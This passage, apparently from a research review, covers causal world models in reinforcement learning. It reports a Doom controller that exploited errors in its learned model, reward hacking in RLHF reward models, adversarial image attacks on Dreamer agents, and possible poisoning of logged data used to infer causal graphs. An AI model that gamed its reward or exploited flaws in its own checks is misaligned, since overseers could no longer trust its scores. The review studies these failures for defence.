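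Ke and colleagues compared two unrestricted world models with two that represent each object separately. Of the latter two, the graph neural network considers every pair of objects, and the modular network can also represent the direction of an influence. Neither has to obey a fixed causal graph, so the experiment assessed graph recovery indirectly instead of counting wrong arrows. It measured how well each model predicted the results of random actions in new episodes and how well an agent using the model could reach a target arrangement of blocks.

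The modular network usually did best, especially with more objects, but every model had trouble with large graphs and long chains of effects. When the number of blocks in the physics environment rose from three to five, the modular network's score for predictions ten steps ahead fell from over 90 to about 50. The weakness on long chains is a concern because a model may fail to predict indirect harms like those in Madapathi's worlds.

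Most models predicted fairly well in the physics environment, but the agents that used them often did only slightly better than an agent acting at random. Prediction scores and agent performance were somewhat correlated for the graph neural network and the modular network, but not consistently across models and settings. The planner may be partly responsible, since it always chose the action with the highest immediate predicted reward. The reward depended on reaching the target arrangement, and the experiment did not measure safety.

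A few wrong arrows can also have a large effect on a task. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wang, Wang and colleagues extended Causal Dynamics Learning, the earlier method with the robot, the two doors and the clock. Their version, CBM, also learns which variables affect the reward. It keeps those variables and their direct and indirect causes, and hides all others from the policy.

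In a simulated environment with a robot and several blocks, a more accurate type of predictor raised the share of correct arrows only from 87.5% to 90.5%. But for the task of picking up a block, the share of variables that the method correctly kept or hid rose from 53.2% to 95.7%. A graph's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it has the arrows a particular task needs.

### Spurious correlations and unfamiliar inputs

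In the video game Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score by relying on the computer's paddle to locate the ball. In a version that hides this paddle, the agent moved the wrong way and missed the ball, even though the ball was still visible.

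Their tool, COMET, is meant to recover a game's exact rules so that agents can avoid such shortcuts. It reads the memory of the program that runs the game and searches for short equations that reproduce how each value changes. A language model then labels the variables. COMET found the memory locations of the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds in Pong from a single game, played by a person and lasting about 8,000 steps.

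COMET also made an error involving the same correlation that misled the agent. The opposing paddle moves towards the ball, but COMET's equation sets the paddle's speed to match the ball's vertical speed, because this rule is simpler and almost always fits. When the ball is below the paddle and travelling upwards, the paddle moves down, but the equation predicts that it will move up. Dillies and colleagues suggest that interventions, such as changing the ball's speed and observing the paddle, could correct this.

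The paper does not train an agent on the extracted rules, so it enforces no graph on a planner and reports neither returns nor safety costs. It shows that agents can depend on spurious variables without any sign of this in their scores, but not that COMET prevents it. (A different method with the same name, from *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), does produce policies. In one of its examples, the model's predictions became inaccurate when objects came close together.)

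CBM provides more direct evidence that removing irrelevant inputs can help. After training, Wang and colleagues replaced every task-irrelevant variable with random noise and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

| Variables available to the policy | Picking up a block, normal / noise | Stacking blocks, normal / noise |
|---|---|---|
| The correct ones for the task | 94% / 94% | 98% / 98% |
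| Those selected by CBM | 94% / 94% | 74% / 74% |
| Those selected by Causal Dynamics Learning | 91% / 0% | 41% / 0% |
| All | 86% / 0% | 31% / 0% |

The policy that used every variable fell from 86% success to complete failure, although nothing relevant to the task had changed. Causal Dynamics Learning also failed, despite its causal graph, because it keeps everything the robot can affect, including blocks that the task does not involve, and noise in those variables ruined the policy. CBM succeeded because it used its graph to limit the policy's inputs to what the task required.

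The test suits CBM because the noise affected only variables that a correct selection ignores. It does not show what happens when a variable that the policy needs has a wrong or unfamiliar value. The experiment also counted successes but not dangerous failures, so a robot that failed by stopping would have scored the same as one that failed by swinging its arm wildly.

### Agents in hazardous environments

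Safety Gym is a benchmark in which simulated robots move towards goals or press buttons among obstacles. It was designed to measure unsafe behaviour as well as rewards. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) tested an agent called STICA on eight of the benchmark's tasks but reported only the rewards. STICA had an average return of 11.9, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent. It had the highest return on six tasks, tied on one and lost clearly on the simplest. These returns don't show how often the robots ran into hazards, and a robot that takes a short cut through hazards may get a higher return than one that goes around them.

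STICA also has no causal restriction on its world model. The model represents what the robot sees as a set of objects, and any object can influence the prediction for any other. Nishimoto and Matsubara state that by "causality" they mean dependency between tokens, the units of information the network processes, not causality in the causal-inference sense. A small network estimates how relevant each object is. The agent's policy network and its value network, which estimates future reward, then give less weight to objects with low scores. When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed this weighting in two tasks, performance dropped substantially. Switching to an object-based world model without the other changes brought only a marginal gain.

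The weights also show a risk of training on reward alone. STICA's value network gave nearly all its weight to the target object. That is sensible if only the target brings reward, but an agent that has to avoid obstacles must also consider them when estimating how good a situation is.

Another task in the paper, from a different benchmark, comes closer to measuring harm because touching a wrong object ends the episode without reward. STICA succeeded in 73.7% of episodes, and the older agent it is based on in 72.7%. With only three training runs, this gap is no evidence of a difference.

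Other work has used a causal graph to avoid risky actions. *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Briglia, 2026) summarises doctoral research on agents that use a Bayesian network while they explore. A Bayesian network is a graph in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables with arrows into it. Before each action, the agent uses the network to predict the reward from every available action, treating each one as an intervention. It rules out those that look risky or unrewarding, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm chooses from the rest. The agent can learn the network beforehand in a simpler environment, which could reduce dangerous trial and error.

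The graph constrains this filter rather than a world model that the agent plans with. Briglia reports safer exploration but gives no figures for safety costs, so the summary does not show how large the improvement was. The filter also relies on predicted reward, so it could let through a harmful but well-rewarded action.

In a version for several robots, each robot learned its own network from its own experience. This improved safety when the robots' tasks were only partly cooperative. The benefit shrank when they had to cooperate closely, because each network left out an important cause, the influence of the other robots.

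### What a higher return can show

FOCUS trained its policy inside the world model and then tested it in the real environment, so its higher returns are evidence that the restricted model led to better decisions there, not just more accurate predictions. If the reward function heavily penalises a harm that occurs often enough, a higher return may also mean less of that harm.

An agent's return combines its rewards and penalties into one number. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 50 for each collision. A robot that makes 20 deliveries and has one collision scores 150, while one that makes 14 deliveries without a collision scores 140. The benchmark ranks the first robot higher, so a researcher who wants to know which is safer has to count the collisions separately.

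Rare accidents are harder to detect, even when they are counted separately. Nishimoto and Matsubara averaged each Safety Gym return over ten episodes, which is reasonable for estimating typical performance. But if an agent has a serious accident in one episode out of a hundred, there is a 90% chance that ten episodes will contain none. It takes about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to establish that one world model causes fewer accidents than another.

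## Studies of exploitation by planners and attackers

Exploitation involves a search for errors in the agent's world model. The agent itself may search for them when it optimises a policy inside the model, or an outsider may do so to make the agent fail. Benchmark returns measure how the agent performs in ordinary conditions, without such a search.

### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) describe the best-known case of model exploitation in *World Models*. They modelled a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers. A second network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and rewarded it for each step it survived, up to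 2,100 steps.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller reached situations unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong. The controller also received the hidden state of the predicting network, which was like letting a player read the game's memory. A bad policy scored higher in the model than better ones did, the kind of reversal that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later defined formally.

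Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model more random. The model assigns probabilities to several possible next states and draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one over 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
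|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who acts at random survives 210 steps in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game.

At a temperature of 0.1, the model never sampled the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the controller did. At higher temperatures, monsters fired again and the fireballs' paths were less predictable, so a trick that relied on a precise error in the model worked only some of the time, and ordinary dodging worked better. At 1.30, the model became too hard to learn from and the average score fell. But the scores of the controller trained at 1.30 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 139 steps compared with 556 at 1.15, so a designer worried about occasional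 disasters might prefer that controller.

This remedy needed no causal graph, but finding the best temperature required testing the controllers in the real game. That would be a poor method where a bad policy does serious damage.

A causal mask might have prevented part of the failure, although this is an inference. If moving aside has no effect on whether a fireball exists, a correct mask would stop the controller from making fireballs vanish that way. It would not have made the monsters fire at low temperatures, because that error came from how the model sampled outcomes, not from which inputs it used. There was also no obvious variable to mask, because the 64 numbers were latent factors and none represented "fireball". Madapathi found that masking latent factors can do harm.

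### Attacks on trained agents

In 2026, three studies tested what happens when an attacker makes small changes to the images that a world-model agent receives. The attacker could not alter the task, the reward or the agent's networks.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WMAttack*, built a program that searches for strong attacks, using the results of each trial to choose the next attack to try. They tested four agents on Atari video games and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. The table gives the average fall in reward, normalised so that tasks are comparable. The normalised fall can exceed 1, presumably because scores in some games can be negative.

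| Agent | Tasks | Normalised fall in reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 26 Atari games | 1.03 |
| DreamerV3 | 20 control tasks | 0.68 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 Atari games | 0.54 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 control tasks | 0.40 |
| TD-MPC2 | 10 control tasks | 0.62 |
| IRIS | 10 Atari games | 0.55 |

The table shows that none of the agents was safe, but it does not rank them reliably because they faced different numbers of tasks. When the program picked its attacks at random, the falls for DreamerV3 were only 0.45 and 0.35, so an evaluator who used only random attacks would have thought the agent about twice as robust as it was. The study did not identify which part of each agent failed.

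Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026, not the CausalNav group) studied that question in *ARB4WM*, using four variants of Dreamer on ten robot manipulation tasks and ten other control tasks. They scored performance across a range of attack strengths, with 1 meaning full marks at every strength. On the manipulation tasks, the most robust variant scored 0.87 when the images contained random noise, but averaged 0.56 under five deliberate attacks. On the other tasks, it scored 0.82 and 0.38. The agents therefore coped with slightly degraded images, but much less well with changes chosen to mislead them.

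Each of the five attacks was designed to disturb a different quantity inside the agent. The next table shows how often each attack did the most damage across 80 combinations of agent and task.

| Quantity the attack aimed to disturb | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Estimate of future reward | 32 |
| Certainty about which action to take | 28 |
| Choice of action | 12 |
| Memory of the current state | 4 |
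| Agreement between the predicted and observed state | 4 |

The last two rows concern the world model itself and account for only 8 of the 80 cases. The world model may also have contributed to the other cases, because every attack had to pass through the network that reads the images and the world model's memory. The memory prolonged the effects of some attacks. On four of the tasks, attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half, even though the attacker changed the same number of images. When the attacker changed only every fourth image, the agents mostly recovered between changes.

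Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed Causal Dynamics Learning, also found in *CIVA* that the estimate of future reward is a weak point. They attacked only DreamerV3, whose score fell from 952 to 704 on a walking task, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 10.1 to 7.1 in the survival game Crafter. The walking score fell by 26%, compared with only 5% when they aimed the same method at the model's prediction of the immediate reward. They ran five episodes per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

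The three studies tested eight agents and describe no causal graph in any of them. They show how vulnerable unrestricted models are, but provide little evidence about how much a mask would help.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes planning with a model from learning in imagination, where the agent trains a policy inside the model and may not use the model's predictions when it acts. The Dreamer agents learn in imagination. When someone attacks a trained Dreamer agent, its world model mainly tracks the current state, while separate networks estimate future reward and choose actions. A mask on the model's predictions would not restrict what those networks use. TD-MPC2 is closer to the planners discussed so far because it compares sequences of actions in its model before acting, but it also has no mask.

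### Other ways in

Attackers can target more than images. *Towards Safe World Models*, which covers 163 works, traces information through six stages, from data collection to the feedback that updates the model, and lists published attacks on each stage. A causal restriction applies to one stage, the prediction of what happens next.

If an agent infers its causal graph from logged data, an attacker who can alter that data might add false records that make a real cause look irrelevant. The mask would then keep the world model from using that cause until somebody revised the graph. No study cited here tested this attack, but it follows from how such methods choose which arrows to include.

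In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (2026), Parmar, who works for an AI security company, also lists weak points for each component. The paper's small experiment measured how strongly an attack's effects carry forward through a model's predictions. The amplification ratio was 2.26 in one recurrent world model and 0.65 in a version with random latent states. Training the first model on attacked examples reduced the effect by 59.5%. A model's design can therefore change its vulnerability a good deal without any causal graph, so a comparison that changes both the architecture and the mask would be hard to interpret.

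### Tests with planted correlations

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, directly tested a milder problem than a deliberate attack. They planted spurious correlations in the training tasks and removed them in the test. Their agent, GRADER, infers a causal graph with independence tests, learns one mechanism per variable and plans with the resulting model. They compared it with the same agent using a full graph, which restricts nothing. This isolates the effect of the graph better than most of the benchmark comparisons do.

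The experiments used three environments. In Stack, the agent stacks objects to match a pattern, and during training objects of the same shape always had the same colour. In Unlock, the agent fetches a key to open a door, and during training the key and door were always in the same row. In Crash, the agent has to cause a collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, and during training the car and pedestrian always started the same distance apart.

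| Task | Correlation intact: full graph | Correlation intact: learned graph | Correlation removed: full graph | Correlation removed: learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 92.9 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 97.6 |
| Unlock | 63.8 | 64.2 | 18.3 | 61.4 |
| Crash | 69.8 | 91.5 | 52.6 | 84.3 |

The Unlock result is the clearest. When the key and the door were always in the same row, the restricted and unrestricted agents performed equally well, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown a difference between them. Once the key and the door could be in different rows, the unrestricted agent lost most of its score, while the restricted one lost very little. Ding and colleagues also tested fixed graphs between the best one and the full one, and the score rose as the graph became more accurate.

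A version that learned from random behaviour scored 13.8 on Unlock even with the correlation intact, compared with 63.8 for the full graph. An agent acting at random rarely reaches the door with the key, so its data contain little evidence that the key matters. Ding and colleagues attribute the low score to the resulting graph, though such data may also have harmed the mechanisms. If a designer can't be sure that the data cover the important events, the unrestricted model may be the safer choice.

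These scores measure success at the task, and in Crash a higher score means more collisions. The result is relevant to exploitation because someone who knew about the correlation could break it on purpose, for instance by moving the key. But the experimenters did not search for the arrangement that would hurt each agent most. The agents also received the true state of the environment, so nobody could attack the network that would normally extract it from images.

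*Seeing is not Believing* (2023) addresses the same problem by learning a graph within the model that predicts the next state and reward. Training finds the graph with a sparsity penalty, which does not test whether an input is a cause.

Faulty sensors are somewhat closer to an attack. Murillo-González and colleagues froze one sensor reading at its last value early in each trial, and repeated this for every variable. Their masked model lost less performance than the unrestricted PETS, by 1.6% on the pole-balancing task and 6.1% on the pushing task. With random noise in the readings, the differences were 1.2% and 13%. An attacker would choose the most harmful fault rather than a random one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the two models differ in size and the masked model's first layer can mix all the readings before the mask applies, so a false reading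 can get around it.

### Reward hacking

Causal methods against reward hacking are most developed for language models, where they restrict the reward model rather than a world model. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. If people preferred answers that happened to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating the factors that determine the true reward from those that do not, such as length and style, and making the predicted reward insensitive to the second group. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), some methods weaken the influence of spurious attributes in this way, while others strengthen the influence of intended ones.

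A world model that learns to predict reward could be restricted in a similar way. The restriction would help if the agent had mistaken a coincidence for a source of reward, but not if the designer had specified the wrong reward, because the loopholes would then actually produce reward and a correct graph would include them. Parmar argues that world models make agents more capable of this kind of reward hacking.

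### What a mask could block

No published study seems to compare the same agent with and without a causal mask, either under attack or under reward hacking, though one may exist because the literature is growing quickly. Without such results, the best guide is to work out what the mask does to a false reading.

In a linear model, the furthest an attacker can shift a prediction is

|w₁|·e₁ + |w₂|·e₂ + …

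where wⱼ is the weight on reading j and eⱼ is how far the attacker can falsify it. The mask sets the weights of non-causes to zero, but it can also increase the weights of the remaining inputs. In the rainy log, ridge regression gave rain and wipers a weight of ½ each, while the masked model gave rain a weight of 1. The table shows how far an attacker could shift the predicted speed on a dry day by making the model treat rain, wipers or both as present.

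| False readings | Unrestricted model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Wipers | 5 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Rain | 5 km/h | 10 km/h |
| Both | 10 km/h | 10 km/h |

The mask stops the wiper attack but makes the rain attack twice as effective, because the model no longer averages the rain sensor's reading with a second source. Whether the mask helps therefore depends on which readings the attacker can alter.

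If an encoder network computes the variables from camera images, one altered image can change several variables at once, including true causes. The mask is applied after the encoder, and it passes false values of true causes just as it passes correct ones. The attacks in the three 2026 studies all enter through the image, so a mask would probably do little against them unless the agent had depended heavily on irrelevant parts of the scene.

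### An experiment that would test this

Madapathi's synthetic worlds would be a good place to start, because the true graph is known, the planner stays the same and the score counts unsafe choices. The random actions in the training log removed most spurious correlations, so the experimenter would have to add some for an unrestricted model to learn. The experimenter would also have to add variables that have no effect on safety, since the safety variable in the current worlds has more causes than any other variable.

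The experimenter would train three versions of the agent on the same log, one with no mask, one with a learned mask and one with the true graph. An attacker would then falsify each version's readings, with the same limit on the size of the changes and the same number of attempts. In one condition the attacker could alter only non-causes, and in another only true causes. In a third, the experimenter would render the variables as an image for the attacker to alter, and all versions would share one encoder. If the reasoning above is right, the mask should help greatly in the first condition, have no effect or do some harm in the second, and help little in the third.

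The attacker would have to design a new attack for each version. Zhang and colleagues found that simple defences, such as compressing the images, recovered part of the lost performance, but less of it when the attacker took the defence into account. The search for attacks would also have to be thorough, because random search greatly underestimated the danger to DreamerV3. If the mask is drawn at random for each prediction, as in the robot model of Murillo-González and colleagues, an attacker may fail only because the randomness hides which changes work. Testing attacks made for the unrestricted version on the masked one would help to detect such failures.

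The main result would be each version's increase in unsafe choices under attack, measured from its own rate without an attacker because those rates may differ between versions. The experimenter would need about 900 episodes per version, as well as several training runs of each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 15% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

Experimenters could use the same agents to test model exploitation without an attacker. Madapathi's planner compares six candidate actions, which gives it few chances to find an error in the model. Experimenters could raise the number of candidates to 60 and then 600, and measure how far the predicted outcome of the chosen action exceeds the real one, much as Ha and Schmidhuber compared scores inside and outside their model. If the mask removes exploitable errors, this gap should grow more slowly with the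 mask on.
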